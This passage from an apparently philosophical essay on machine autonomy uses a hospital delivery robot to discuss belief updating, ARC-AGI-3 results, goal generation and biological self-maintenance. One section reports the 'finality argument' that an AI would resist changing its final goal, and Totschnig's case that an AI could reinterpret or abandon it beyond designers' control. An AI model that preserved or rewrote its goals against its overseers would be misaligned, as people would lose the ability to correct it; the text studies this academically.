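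The result is easier to see with 1,000 trips. The corridor is blocked on 100 of them, and the alarm sounds on 90 of those. It is clear on the other 900, and the alarm sounds on 45. So 90 of the 135 alarms, or two in three, are genuine. If no alarm sounds, the probability of a blockage falls to about 0.01.

This new information can change the robot's route. With the journey times used earlier, the main corridor takes 4 + 6*p* minutes on average, where *p* is the probability that it is blocked, and the service corridor takes seven minutes. Before the alarm, the main corridor averages 4.6 minutes, so it is the better choice. After the alarm, it averages eight, so the robot should use the service corridor. A second alarm would raise the probability of a blockage to about 0.97 if it came from a sensor whose mistakes are independent of the first sensor's. If both sensors react to the same cleaning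 machine, the second alarm raises the probability much less.

Over many trips, the robot can also learn the numbers in the formula, such as how often the corridor is blocked at noon or how reliable the sensor is. This is still learning within a fixed model, in which the corridor can only be blocked or clear.

### Adding a concept

Suppose the robot's model contains a clear corridor and one blocked by a shut door, but no flooded one. The robot detects reflections on the floor and slipping wheels. Its model gives these readings a probability of 0.001 in a clear corridor and 0.0001 in a blocked one. Starting again from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the same formula raises the probability that the corridor is clear to about 0.99, even though readings this unlikely in both cases should suggest that neither description is right.

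The arithmetic is correct, but the formula only divides probability among the possibilities in the model. A flood isn't one of them, so no amount of evidence can make the robot consider one likely. The robot could still detect the problem by checking how well its whole model predicted the readings. Their overall probability was 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00091, or about one in 1,100. The robot could respond to such a low probability by looking for something missing from its model.

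One surprising reading isn't enough, because a robot that takes ten readings a second will get one that rare by chance about every two minutes. Any exact camera image is also extremely improbable, so the robot has to compare how well its model is predicting now with how well it usually predicts. A long run of bad predictions is a better trigger, and so is a plan that keeps failing for no reason the robot can find. A person can also tell the robot that the floor is wet.

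Noticing the gap depends partly on self-awareness, since the robot has to recognise a limit in its own knowledge. Sifakis includes self-awareness among the self-fulfilment conditions, which he considers the most challenging kind. His example is a car that discovers its map is several years out of date and sets itself the goal of updating it. But a new map mostly adds roads, which the car already understands, while a flood requires a new category.

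Forming that category is harder than revising a probability because the robot has no list of candidates to choose from. After one flood, many descriptions fit its experience, including "shiny floor", "the corridor beside the X-ray department" and "Tuesday morning". It has to find the features that will matter next time, learn how water affects its brakes and motors, and connect this knowledge to its goals. Experiments would help it choose between the descriptions, as they helped the four-legged robot, but driving into water is risky for a robot that carries medicine.

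Designers can avoid part of the problem by adding a possibility called "something else". Suppose they give it a prior probability of 0.01, reduce the other two in proportion, and assume that such odd readings have a probability of 0.2 when something outside the model is happening. The same reflections and wheel slip would then raise the probability of "something else" to about 0.69. The robot could stop and call a porter even though its model doesn't include water. This would keep it safe, but it would call a porter for every flood until somebody taught it what a flood was or it learned this by itself.

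### The designer's knowledge and the agent's own

In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's most widely used textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. They compare such an agent to a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance to its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the hole. Evolution has built in the assumption that the beetle still has the ball, and the beetle can't correct that assumption when it is false.

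The planner that drives into water because its model doesn't include water has the same problem as the beetle. Russell and Norvig still expect an agent to start with some built-in knowledge, because without any knowledge or experience it could only act at random. They expect it to depend less on that built-in knowledge over time.

Their criterion makes autonomy depend on an agent's history. Suppose one robot explores a hospital for a month and builds a map, and an engineer copies the map into a second robot of the same model. From then on they contain the same information and behave identically, but the first relies on its own learning and the second on knowledge from the engineer. Neither a behavioural specification nor a list of internal functions could distinguish them. It seems odd to call the first more autonomous for that reason alone. The ability to correct the map when it is wrong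 is what matters for the next flood, and since the robots are identical, either both have it or neither does.

The knowledge in a trained neural network is also hard to attribute. A network may have learned to steer from thousands of recorded deliveries, but its designers selected the recordings and other robots made the journeys. If its weights never change after it reaches the hospital, it depends on that training as completely as a conventional program depends on its code. Russell and Norvig's idea is therefore most useful for asking what an agent can still learn after its designers have finished building and training it.

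### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a test of 135 small games made by the Foundation's studio. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. It is told only that it is playing a game and should win, so it has to discover what the keys do, which patterns are objects, how they behave and what counts as winning. Later levels combine rules that the agent can learn in earlier ones.

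The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. They rely on what the designers call *core knowledge*, such as knowing that objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. The Foundation reports that people can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each one finished it without preparation.

The score depends on how many actions an agent takes compared with people who completed the same level. The ratio is squared, so an agent that needs 100 actions where the human baseline is ten gets 1 per cent for that level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, an agent that matched people on the first and then got stuck would score one-fifteenth, or 6.7 per cent. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, and the other three scored between 0.10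 and 0.40 per cent.

Models then improved very quickly. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep. An adapted setup uses the developer's software to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both setups, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports most of the later results. The adapted figure for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't label the setup, but its scores for the two other recent models match Faisal's adapted scores.

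| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably adapted) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

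These models do more than revise probabilities. In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game, naming the mechanisms it had found and the changes they allowed. In a separate experiment where it could also write and run code, it played a maze game with guards. It began with a program for finding its way, added another for combat, then a third for guards that patrolled. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. The delivery robot needs to do something very similar when its model cannot represent water.

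The games still leave out much of what would make a flood difficult for a hospital robot. Each new rule in a game combines ideas about objects, movement and space that the designers expect every player to have, much as Bongard's robot combined known parts into a body. The images are simple, the rules are deterministic, and the game pauses while the agent thinks. The hospital robot would have to pick out the water in a camera image while people walked past, and it couldn't undo a wrong move.

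Training could also make the games less new than they look. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives evidence that this happened with the two earlier versions of the test, because Google's Gemini 3 correctly used their colour code in its reasoning without being told it. The Foundation therefore keeps 110 of the 135 games private and gives most of them different rules from the public ones. This makes a model unlikely to succeed by remembering particular games, although practice on many similar ones might still help.

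### Do notes count as learning?

While a language model plays these games, its weights don't change, so everything it discovers is in its notes or in the reasoning it keeps. This record greatly affects its scores. The Decoder, a technology news site, explains in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing older material raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. GPT-6 Astra benefited more from keeping its earlier work than from reasoning longer about each move. It scored 96.7 per cent in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7 per cent in the standard setup at maximum effort.

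Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, take this further with a system called Schema. In Schema, a model decides which patterns in the grid are objects, writes the rules of the game as a program, tests the program against everything that has happened, and uses it to plan. Using Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Schema scored 99 per cent on the public games. This slightly overstates its ability, because it replayed the games on which it scored lower with the stronger model and kept the better score, and the public games are the easier ones. But the weights of both models stayed the same throughout.

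If learning means acquiring information from experience and using it to act better, a system can learn by adding to its notes, even if its network stays fixed. A policy can depend on an agent's history, so a system with a fixed policy can still behave differently because of what has happened to it. One might object that only the notes have changed, but a delivery robot that records how slow the service corridor is at noon and then avoids it is also running an unchanged program. Most people would still say that the robot had learned something about the corridor.

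Notes have limits that changes to the weights might not have. In the standard setup, a model keeps its notes only until the end of a game, so it starts the fiftieth game with no more experience than the first. The people who run the test chose this limit, and a hospital could let its robot keep notes for years. Some skills are also hard to write down. The robot can use a note to remember that a shiny floor near the X-ray department is probably wet, but a note may not help it much in judging how gently to brake as its wheels begin to slip.

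## Can a machine form goals of its own?

The morning after a flood, a hospital robot stops at the entrance to the main corridor and checks whether the floor is dry, though nobody told it to. It may not have formed a goal of its own, because at least four abilities could explain the check.

- *Selecting a goal.* The robot's engineers stored a list of goals that includes "inspect the main corridor", and the robot picked that one.
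- *Deriving a subgoal.* The robot has to deliver medicine by way of the corridor, and its plan works only if the floor is dry.
- *Generating a goal.* The robot has added "inspect the corridors after a leak" to its goals, and it does so even when it has nothing to deliver.
- *Revising the standards for goals.* The engineers had the robot judge goals by how much they improve deliveries. It now also counts the condition of the building, which makes inspections worthwhile for their own sake.

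Someone watching the robot that morning couldn't tell which explanation was right. Cancelling the delivery would help them find out, because a robot that looked at the floor only as a subgoal of the delivery would then have no reason to look.

Any planner can derive subgoals, and Sifakis's goal manager selects among stored goals, so the disagreement about autonomy is mostly about generating goals and revising standards. *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems* (Gomila and Müller, 2012) defines a cognitive system as one that learns from experience and uses its knowledge flexibly to achieve its own goals. Under this definition, a system without its own goals isn't cognitive, however much it knows. It is difficult to work out what makes a goal the system's own.

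### Goals from motivations

Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno equate autonomy with generating one's own goals. In *Autonomy: Variable and Generative*, written with Steve Munroe, they trace these goals to *motivations*, lasting preferences that give an agent reasons to pursue goals but don't describe anything to achieve. In their example, greed is a motivation, and robbing a bank is a goal that greed might produce.

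Their framework distinguishes objects, agents and autonomous agents. An *object* has abilities, such as a knife's ability to cut. It becomes an *agent* when it serves a goal, even somebody else's, so a knife is an agent while a diner cuts a steak with it. An *autonomous agent* also has motivations. This sense of "agent" is much looser than the usual one, but it distinguishes serving a goal from producing one. A robot that rivets panels onto aircraft is an agent in the same way as the knife, and would be autonomous only if it also had motivations.

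Luck and colleagues represent each motivation by its kind, its strength and whether that strength is fixed. Suppose a hospital robot has the motivations (punctuality, 0.5, fixed) and (energy, 0.2, variable), and the stronger one controls its behavior. The robot starts the day making deliveries. As its battery runs down, the strength of the energy motivation rises to 0.8, and the robot looks for a goal that would lower it, such as driving to a charger. Before adding the goal, the robot checks that it is new and doesn't conflict with its other goals. It may replace some of those with the new goal if that would satisfy its motivations better.

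The robot selects its new goal from what the framework calls a repository of known goals, although Luck and colleagues call this generation. Sifakis's stored goals for restoring an operating condition work in much the same way. Motivations add an explanation of why a robot may respond differently to the same surroundings, such as passing the charger at nine o'clock and stopping there at noon. To generate a goal in the stricter sense, the robot would have to use its motivations to construct one that wasn't in the repository.

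### Taking on someone else's goal

Delivery robots and human porters both get most of their goals from other people. Castelfranchi argued in 1995 that an agent can adopt another agent's goal and remain autonomous if it already has goals that don't come from anyone else's will. It must also choose whether to adopt the new goal by weighing it against its existing ones, and adopt it because it believes that doing so will help it achieve a goal of its own. Other agents can't write a goal directly into such an agent. They can only influence its goals by changing its beliefs, for example by convincing it that helping now will earn a favour later.

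Luck and colleagues take a similar view. Suppose Steve is using a cup as a paperweight and Mark wants it for his tea. Mark can take the cup, at the risk of a quarrel with Steve. If he wanted help from an autonomous agent, he would have to persuade it, and it would agree only if agreeing served its motivations. In their framework, autonomous agents must produce goals from their own motivations, because if every agent got its goals from another, the chain would never end.

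A porter who fetches a blanket for a nurse meets Castelfranchi's conditions easily, since the porter wants to keep the job and could refuse. A robot that adds every request to its queue doesn't meet them. A robot that weighs the request against its deliveries comes closer. But it probably agrees because its engineers gave it the goal of being useful to staff, and that goal came from someone else's will.

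A hospital might well prefer the robot with the queue to one that fetches a blanket only if it sees some advantage in doing so. Luck and colleagues warn that agents with their strong form of autonomy could be very dangerous if they controlled tanks or missiles, and that other kinds of control may suit safety-critical systems better. By their definition, nobody can control such an agent's autonomy from outside, so its designers would have to rely on the motivations they built in.

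### Goals that respond to surprises

*Goal-driven autonomy* is a method agents use to form goals when events don't go as planned. It has four steps, which the burst pipe can illustrate.

1. The agent *detects a discrepancy*. Its plan predicted that it would reach the junction in 20 seconds, but after 30 it is still in the corridor and its wheels are slipping.
2. It *explains the discrepancy* by looking for an event it didn't observe that would account for what it did observe. A burst pipe would explain both the slipping and the reflections on the floor.
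3. It *formulates a goal* that suits the explanation, such as warning the other robots.
4. It *manages its goals* by deciding how the new one fits with the old ones. The medicine is urgent, so the robot might send the warning at once but leave a closer inspection until after the delivery.

A planner then works out how to achieve the active goals. The explanation matters because the same symptom can call for different goals. If the floor is wet because a cleaner has just mopped it, the robot only has to slow down, and warning every other robot about a burst pipe would send them on a pointless detour.

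Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, tested a program called ARTUE that follows these steps. ARTUE directed ships in a simulator for training naval officers, in scenarios where unexpected events could make the original goal the wrong one. The full program did better than versions that lacked some of the steps. This supports the idea that an agent in a changing environment needs to reconsider what it is trying to do as well as how to do it. It is weaker evidence that a machine can form new kinds of goals, because the researchers wrote the rules linking situations to goals.

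A robot with such rules does generate goals in a modest sense. If an engineer wrote "after a hazard, warn every robot nearby", the robot can form the goal "warn robot 7 about the leak outside the X-ray department". That goal may never have been on any list, but the robot has only filled in the details of the engineer's rule.

### Choosing what to practise

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) surveys agents that set themselves goals in order to learn. "Autotelic" joins the Greek words for "self" and "goal". For these agents, a goal consists of a description and a test. The agent's policy takes the description, such as "trolley at the window", as input along with what the agent senses, so one policy can serve many goals. The test determines whether the agent has succeeded. The agent picks a goal, attempts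 it, scores the attempt and adjusts its policy. It can also learn from failure. If it tries to push the trolley to the door and the trolley ends up at the window, it can treat the attempt as a successful example of pushing a trolley to the window.

The agent needs a way to choose which goal to practise next. A common criterion is *learning progress*, the recent change in how often the agent succeeds at a goal. Suppose a delivery robot has measured its competence at three tasks before and after a round of practice.

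| Task | Competence before | Competence after | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: drive through an open doorway | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| B: push a heavy door | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| C: pull a door open | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The robot practises pushing heavy doors because that is the skill it is improving fastest. Practising its worst skill would have kept it trying to pull doors open, which it cannot do, while practising its best would have kept it driving through open doorways. Once it can push heavy doors reliably, its progress will slow and it will move on to another skill.

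If the robot practised only B, it wouldn't notice if C became possible, say after an engineer fitted a gripper. It could instead choose among the three at random a fifth of the time and in proportion to progress the rest of the time. It would then practise B about 83 per cent of the time, A about 10 per cent and C about 7 per cent. Designers can also count falls in competence as well as gains. If competence at A later fell from 0.96 to 0.80, the change of 0.16 would lead the robot to practise doorways again before it forgot any more.

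An agent that picks one of three listed tasks is only selecting a goal. It generates goals when it draws them from a large space of possibilities, for example by choosing a position for the trolley that nobody listed. An agent that describes its goals in words can also recombine them. Having learned to push a door and fetch a tray, it might try to push a tray. However, *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that in methods like these an engineered signal or generator still defines what counts as progress. The robot may set itself goals that its designers never thought of, but it judges them by the designers' standard.

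### The designer behind the goal

This suggests a general objection to the idea that machines can have goals of their own. A machine produces every goal by some rule, and its designer supplied either that rule or the procedure by which the machine learned it. The chain ends with a person however many steps one adds, so the goals belong to that person and the machine only fills in the details.

One reply is that human motives have unchosen origins too. Nobody decides to be hungry or curious, and upbringing accounts for much of what people later value. If unchosen origins ruled out autonomy, no human would be autonomous.

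Defenders of the objection can answer that evolution had no plans for anybody, whereas a designer wants something from the machine. This difference matters a lot while the designer is still in control, because a robot whose motivations the hospital can overwrite at any time has little control over its goals. But the designer's intentions seem less important once the designer no longer has any influence. If an identical robot came together by accident in a scrapyard, it would form the same goals in the same situations, and it would be odd to call only the accidental one autonomous.

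Another reply is that autonomy comes in degrees. Luck and colleagues reject this in theory because they hold that an agent either can generate its own goals or can't. Wheeler defends it with three questions from the philosopher Margaret Boden about the mechanisms that direct an agent's behaviour. How far has the agent's own experience shaped them? How far do they arise from the agent's own workings rather than from an outside design, as the shape of a flock arises from birds that each follow a few simple rules? How far can the agent examine and change them? Experience has done little to shape ARTUE's hand-written rules. It does more to shape a robot that practises whatever it is improving at, but the robot can't examine the rule that makes it pursue learning progress and decide to drop it.

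The objection also fails to distinguish supplying a goal from supplying a way of producing goals. An engineer who tells a robot to practise whatever it is improving at hasn't told it to practise pushing doors, just as the programmers of a route planner haven't told it which route to take. The designer's role therefore doesn't stop a machine from generating goals.

The objection has more force against revising standards. A robot that stops valuing speed and starts valuing tidiness must have had some reason for the change, and if the reason came from a standard it already had, that standard hasn't changed. Wheeler thinks a fully autonomous agent could adopt new values in response to evidence, and cites a proposal that the brain does this by Bayesian inference, the kind of calculation a robot can use to update the probability that a corridor is blocked. The proposal shows how a machine might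 do the calculation. An alarm is evidence that a corridor is blocked, but it is much less clear what would be evidence that tidiness matters.

### Could an AI give up its final goal?

A *final goal* is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Several writers on the long-term risks of AI, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argue that a rational agent would never choose to change its final goal. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) calls their reasoning the finality argument and tries to refute it.

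According to the argument, an agent judges every option by its current final goal, and by that standard changing the goal is nearly always a mistake. Suppose a robot's final goal is to deliver as much medicine as possible. If it keeps this goal, it will deliver 200 packages a week. If it switches to tidying corridors, it will deliver 20 packages and tidy 500 corridors. The robot keeps its goal because that way it delivers more medicine, and tidy corridors have no value under its current goal.

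If this is right, there is reason for both fear and hope. Bostrom imagines that people tell a superhumanly capable AI to produce paper clips, and it turns the whole universe into them. But an AI with the goal of serving humanity would be just as persistent, so writers who accept the argument think it is very important to get the goal right.

Totschnig considers two objections and admits that the other side can plausibly answer both. The first is that people sometimes change the purpose of their lives, but perhaps they do so only because evolution never gave them a clear final goal. The second is that refusing to reconsider a goal seems unintelligent, but that may be a human judgement that other kinds of mind needn't share.

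His main objection is that the argument wrongly separates what an agent wants from what it believes. An agent understands its goal through its picture of the world, so learning can change what the goal means to it. In an example he takes from Petersen, an AI has used up all the paper, and all the people who might clip it together, and has to decide whether the objects it makes still count as paper clips. Stating the goal in technical terms wouldn't entirely solve the problem. Scientists define the metre by how far light travels in a vacuum in a fraction of a second, and each of those terms depends on theories that could turn out to be wrong. If an agent today had a goal that mentioned phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, it would have to guess what its makers would have wanted if they had known that phlogiston doesn't exist.

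Totschnig concludes that an AI that reinterprets its goal in this way determines its own goal, for all practical purposes. He is right that people may be unable to predict how a learning agent will interpret the words they give it, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to control it by choosing those words well. But unpredictable behaviour isn't enough for autonomy, because a porter who misunderstands an order may also do something nobody expected without having chosen a new purpose.

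Totschnig also argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world would ask whether its goal was valid. It would know that a goal has force only if some value supports it, and would adopt only goals that its own values supported. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will, but Totschnig expects the AI to change its original goal whichever view is right.

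Totschnig considers this argument incontrovertible, but an agent could know that its goal lacks justification without being moved to give it up. A chess program could store a correct proof that winning at chess doesn't matter and still play the highest-scoring move, unless something connected the proof to its choice of moves. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on the paper, reads Totschnig as saying that an agent's values control how it changes its goals. If so, the values take over the role of the final goal, and a defender of the finality argument can ask why the agent would ever change its values.

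The finality argument is narrower than its conclusion suggests, because it applies only to an agent that has one clear final goal and measures every option against it. Its defenders admit that people aren't like this, and it is far from obvious that a language model is, since its behaviour comes from training on a huge variety of text and tasks. The argument also covers only what an agent would choose. A robot could lose its final goal through a fault or further training without deciding to.

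### Language models with nothing to do

Researchers have begun to test what language-model agents do when nobody gives them a task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran agents built on six models, with three runs per model. Each agent worked through ten cycles, and its output at the end of each cycle became its input for the next. It could store memories and send messages to a human operator, but it couldn't run code. Szeider told it in the prompt that it had no external task and could choose what to do.

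In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project. One agent, built on OpenAI's o3, studied how ants find routes and designed an algorithm in which simulated ants also mark paths to avoid. It wrote a program to test the idea and found four bugs by tracing through the code. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. One, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its own notes first. In the other seven, the agents philosophised about their own nature. The agents' behaviour depended heavily on the model. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy, while Grok 4 did something different each time.

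These agents had some guidance. The prompt described them as "designed for continuous exploration" and told them to choose what to explore, so a project about ants could be a subgoal of exploring. The operator also answered the agents' messages, and told the Gemini agent that the aim was to see what emerged when it could investigate whatever interested it. Szeider thinks the most plausible explanation for the agents' behavior is their training on human writing.

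In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) found much less activity. They gave ten models access to the working files of fictional public services, including a hospital planning staff cover for its wards. In 1,800 runs, the prompt left the agent free to choose what to do, for example with the words "Do what you want." Agents looked at the records in 96.9 per cent of these runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7 per cent. When asked for a short summary of the files, agents produced something in 86.0 per cent of runs.

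The two studies conflict less than they appear to from these figures. Kozachek and Srivastava class a run as idle if the agent reaches the time or turn limit without writing a file, so an agent that spent the whole run philosophising could count as idle. Their agents also could not ask anyone a question, and in 32.4 per cent of the runs they said they needed an instruction. Several of the models were small, and none was among the leading models of late 2026. The share of runs with a product ranged from zero for Gemma 3 12B to 90 per cent for Apertus 8B, but more than half of Apertus's runs produced only boilerplate.

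The files also contained problems for an agent to find, such as gaps in the records and reviews awaiting a decision. Nine of the models mentioned at least one of these problems in 72 per cent of their open-ended runs but worked on one in only 4.3 per cent. In the terms of goal-driven autonomy, they usually detected a discrepancy but rarely formulated a goal. This isn't a fixed limit of language models, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a problem in 87 per cent of runs with a prompt to look at the files and see what needed doing. It also contradicted the records in 35 per cent of runs, so a hospital might not want to let it act on its own initiative.

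### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos and colleagues had thirteen agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 each spend 30 hours controlling a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents had no task, and software told them to continue whenever they stopped. They climbed, built towers and bowled the rock at rows of cubes. They also made up rules, such as having to circle a monument by hopping from block to block without touching the ground.

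They learned from this too, although no measure of learning progress guided them. In later tests, they put an average of 10.3 objects on top of the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for agents that had never been there. Six of them had discovered that throwing a block in mid-jump sends it much higher, which the researchers hadn't known their simulator allowed.

The agents had a file describing them as naturally curious and easily bored, which looks like a motivation in Luck and d'Inverno's sense. But five more agents, run without the file and with a shorter prompt, showed no clear difference in their range of activities. Agents built on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had the file but did far fewer kinds of things. The underlying model therefore seems to have mattered more than the description of its character.

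*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that current language-model agents explore at random rather than out of curiosity, and that open-ended curiosity would require an agent to originate what it investigates. The island runs are evidence against this as a general claim. When a throw went unusually far, one agent guessed that a block inherits the speed of whoever throws it. It predicted that a throw made while falling would land short, tried it, and was right. Random exploration might have produced the same throw, but not as a test of that guess.

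Some of these agents did have goals, in the sense of conditions they acted to bring about. The evidence is their behaviour, since a language model can write that it wants anything. One agent tried to reach the highest point and failed, found an hour later that it could use the rock as a step, and got there. Another used its notes to resume an unfinished juggling challenge after its conversation had restarted. It recorded 50 successful cycles in 2.4 seconds, realised that a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter conditions. It had corrected its test of success, but not its standard for whether juggling was worth doing.

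It is harder to say where the goals came from. Developers train language models to respond to prompts, so a model that invents a project when told "do what you want" may simply be complying. Some designs build in an instruction to set goals. The agent described in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) has a step in its loop for setting its own task, so it chooses the task but not whether to have one. *OpenLife* (Masumori, 2026) regards agents that pursue human-defined tasks as sophisticated automation, and proposes basing an autonomous agent's norms on what it needs to continue existing.

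The island runs also don't show how firmly the agents held their goals, because nobody gave them anything else to do. Researchers could give an agent an unrelated task when it is halfway through building a tower, and see whether it returns to the tower without a reminder after finishing the task. They could then move the cubes out of reach and see whether it looks for another way to build the tower or takes up something else.

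## Must an autonomous system maintain itself, as organisms do?

Some biologists and philosophers think a system is autonomous only if it produces and maintains itself, because only then does anything matter to it and only then does it have goals of its own. A bacterium that stops swimming toward sugar may starve, while an agent that gives up building a tower on a simulated island loses nothing. By this standard, today's robots and language models aren't autonomous, however well they plan.

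### How a cell makes itself

The biologists Francisco Varela and Humberto Maturana developed this view in the 1970s. In *The Creative Circle*, Varela calls autonomy the counterpart of control and argues that scientists can describe it as exactly as control. He bases his description on *organisational closure*. A system is organisationally closed if its processes depend on one another to exist and together form a unit that is distinct from its surroundings.

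A living cell is the standard example. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes three processes that keep it going.

1. Metabolism turns nutrients into proteins, fats and other large molecules.
2. The proteins fold into their working shapes, and the fats assemble into a membrane. Both need carefully regulated conditions inside the cell.
3. The membrane and the transport proteins in it maintain those conditions by letting nutrients in and waste out.

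The third process supplies the first with nutrients, which completes the circle. If any of the three stops, the others soon stop too. "Closed" describes this circle of dependence and doesn't mean the cell is sealed. It constantly exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings and would die if it couldn't.

Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, warn that people often confuse closure with feedback. They interpret closure as a circle of causes through which living things produce the conditions of their own existence. A thermostat works by feedback, but its heating cycle does not produce the thermostat. They also list eight related notions of closure from different fields, so the idea is less settled than the example of the cell suggests.

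Closure matters for autonomy because it gives the system a point of view. Varela (1997) argues that events have significance for an organism because they affect the identity it maintains. Sugar, for example, is significant as food only because there are cells that need it.

### Behaviour and constitution

*Autonomy: a review and a reappraisal* (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007) distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. *Behavioural autonomy*, the kind engineers usually have in mind, is a capacity for stable or flexible interaction with an environment, whether the system made itself or a designer made it. A system has *constitutive autonomy* if its own processes produce and maintain it. The delivery robot has a good deal of behavioural autonomy but no constitutive autonomy.

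The behavioural notion of autonomy covers both machines and animals, but it is so easy to satisfy that the word "autonomy" may mean very little. The constitutive notion is more precise, but it applies to hardly anything except organisms. Varela, Maturana and their colleague Ricardo Uribe accepted this result in 1974 and described machines as "by constitution non-autonomous".

In 2007, Froese and colleagues proposed treating autonomous behaviour and self-maintenance as separate dimensions of autonomy. They wrote that artificial agents had become more autonomous in their behaviour since the early 1990s, but that very little research had addressed self-maintenance. The same is probably true of the years since. A robotaxi can handle far more than the robots of that time could, but it still doesn't make any of its own parts.

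### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, turn the biological view into a test. They derive three conditions from the ordinary idea of an agent as a system that does something by itself according to goals or norms. The system must define itself as an individual, be the active source of its interaction with its environment, and regulate that interaction by its own norms. The verdicts on the robot in this table come from applying their reasoning to a new case.

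| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Own norms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kitten that its mother warms | Yes | No, the mother is | Yes, it needs to stay warm |
| A person with a tremor from Parkinson's disease | Yes | Yes | No, the tremor serves no norm |
| A bacterium swimming toward sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robot delivering medicine | No | In part | No |

*Individuality.* The robot is a single object because somebody bolted its parts together and people find it useful to treat them as one. If a central computer steered three robots, the hospital could call them one agent or three, and no fact about the machines would decide which was right. A cell, by contrast, makes its own boundary by building a membrane. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every agent needed an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, that observer would need another observer, and so on.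 This shows that some things must mark themselves off, but not that every agent must, because the chain could end with the people who built the robot.

*Being the source.* It would be simplest to say that an agent supplies the energy for its actions, but a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and is still acting. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for control over the conditions of the interaction:

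d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>*T*</sub>(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*

The first two equations describe how the state of the system, *S*, and the state of the environment, *E*, change each other under a set of conditions, *Q*, and they treat the system and the environment alike. The third breaks this symmetry because the system itself changes some of the conditions, *p*, for some period *T*. For example, a person who dives off a cliff falls in almost the same way as one who slips, but the diver's muscles caused the fall.

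The robot meets this condition fairly well. When it rolls into a lift, it changes its own situation, even though the lift then does all the moving. If a porter pushes it in, the porter makes the change. The robot doesn't fully meet the condition because the theory requires the whole self-maintaining system to drive the change, and no such system exists here.

A bacterium that swims toward poison has failed by a norm that comes from its own need to survive, whereas a planet can't fail to obey gravity. If the robot arrives late, it has failed the patient and the hospital, but the lateness doesn't harm the robot itself.

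### Why recharging isn't enough

Suppose the robot interrupts its round to recharge when its battery falls to 15 per cent. It now seems to have a need of its own, much like a hungry animal. Battery charge is also one of the operating conditions in Sifakis's account of self-awareness. Defenders of the biological view reject the comparison for three reasons.

The first is that engineers chose the threshold and the remedy. Barandiaran and colleagues treat a part as an outside constraint, even if it is physically inside the system, when it regulates by a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest of the system. This description fits the 15 per cent rule, but it is less convincing for the robot's need for power, because a flat battery would stop the robot whether or not anyone had written a rule.

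The second reason is that the robot doesn't need charge to exist. A robot with a flat battery stays in one piece, and somebody can recharge it a month later. Jaeger notes that people can store, erase and reload a program without affecting how well it works, whereas a cell must keep working to hold itself together. This difference is real but not sharp, since clinics keep human embryos frozen for years and some later develop normally.

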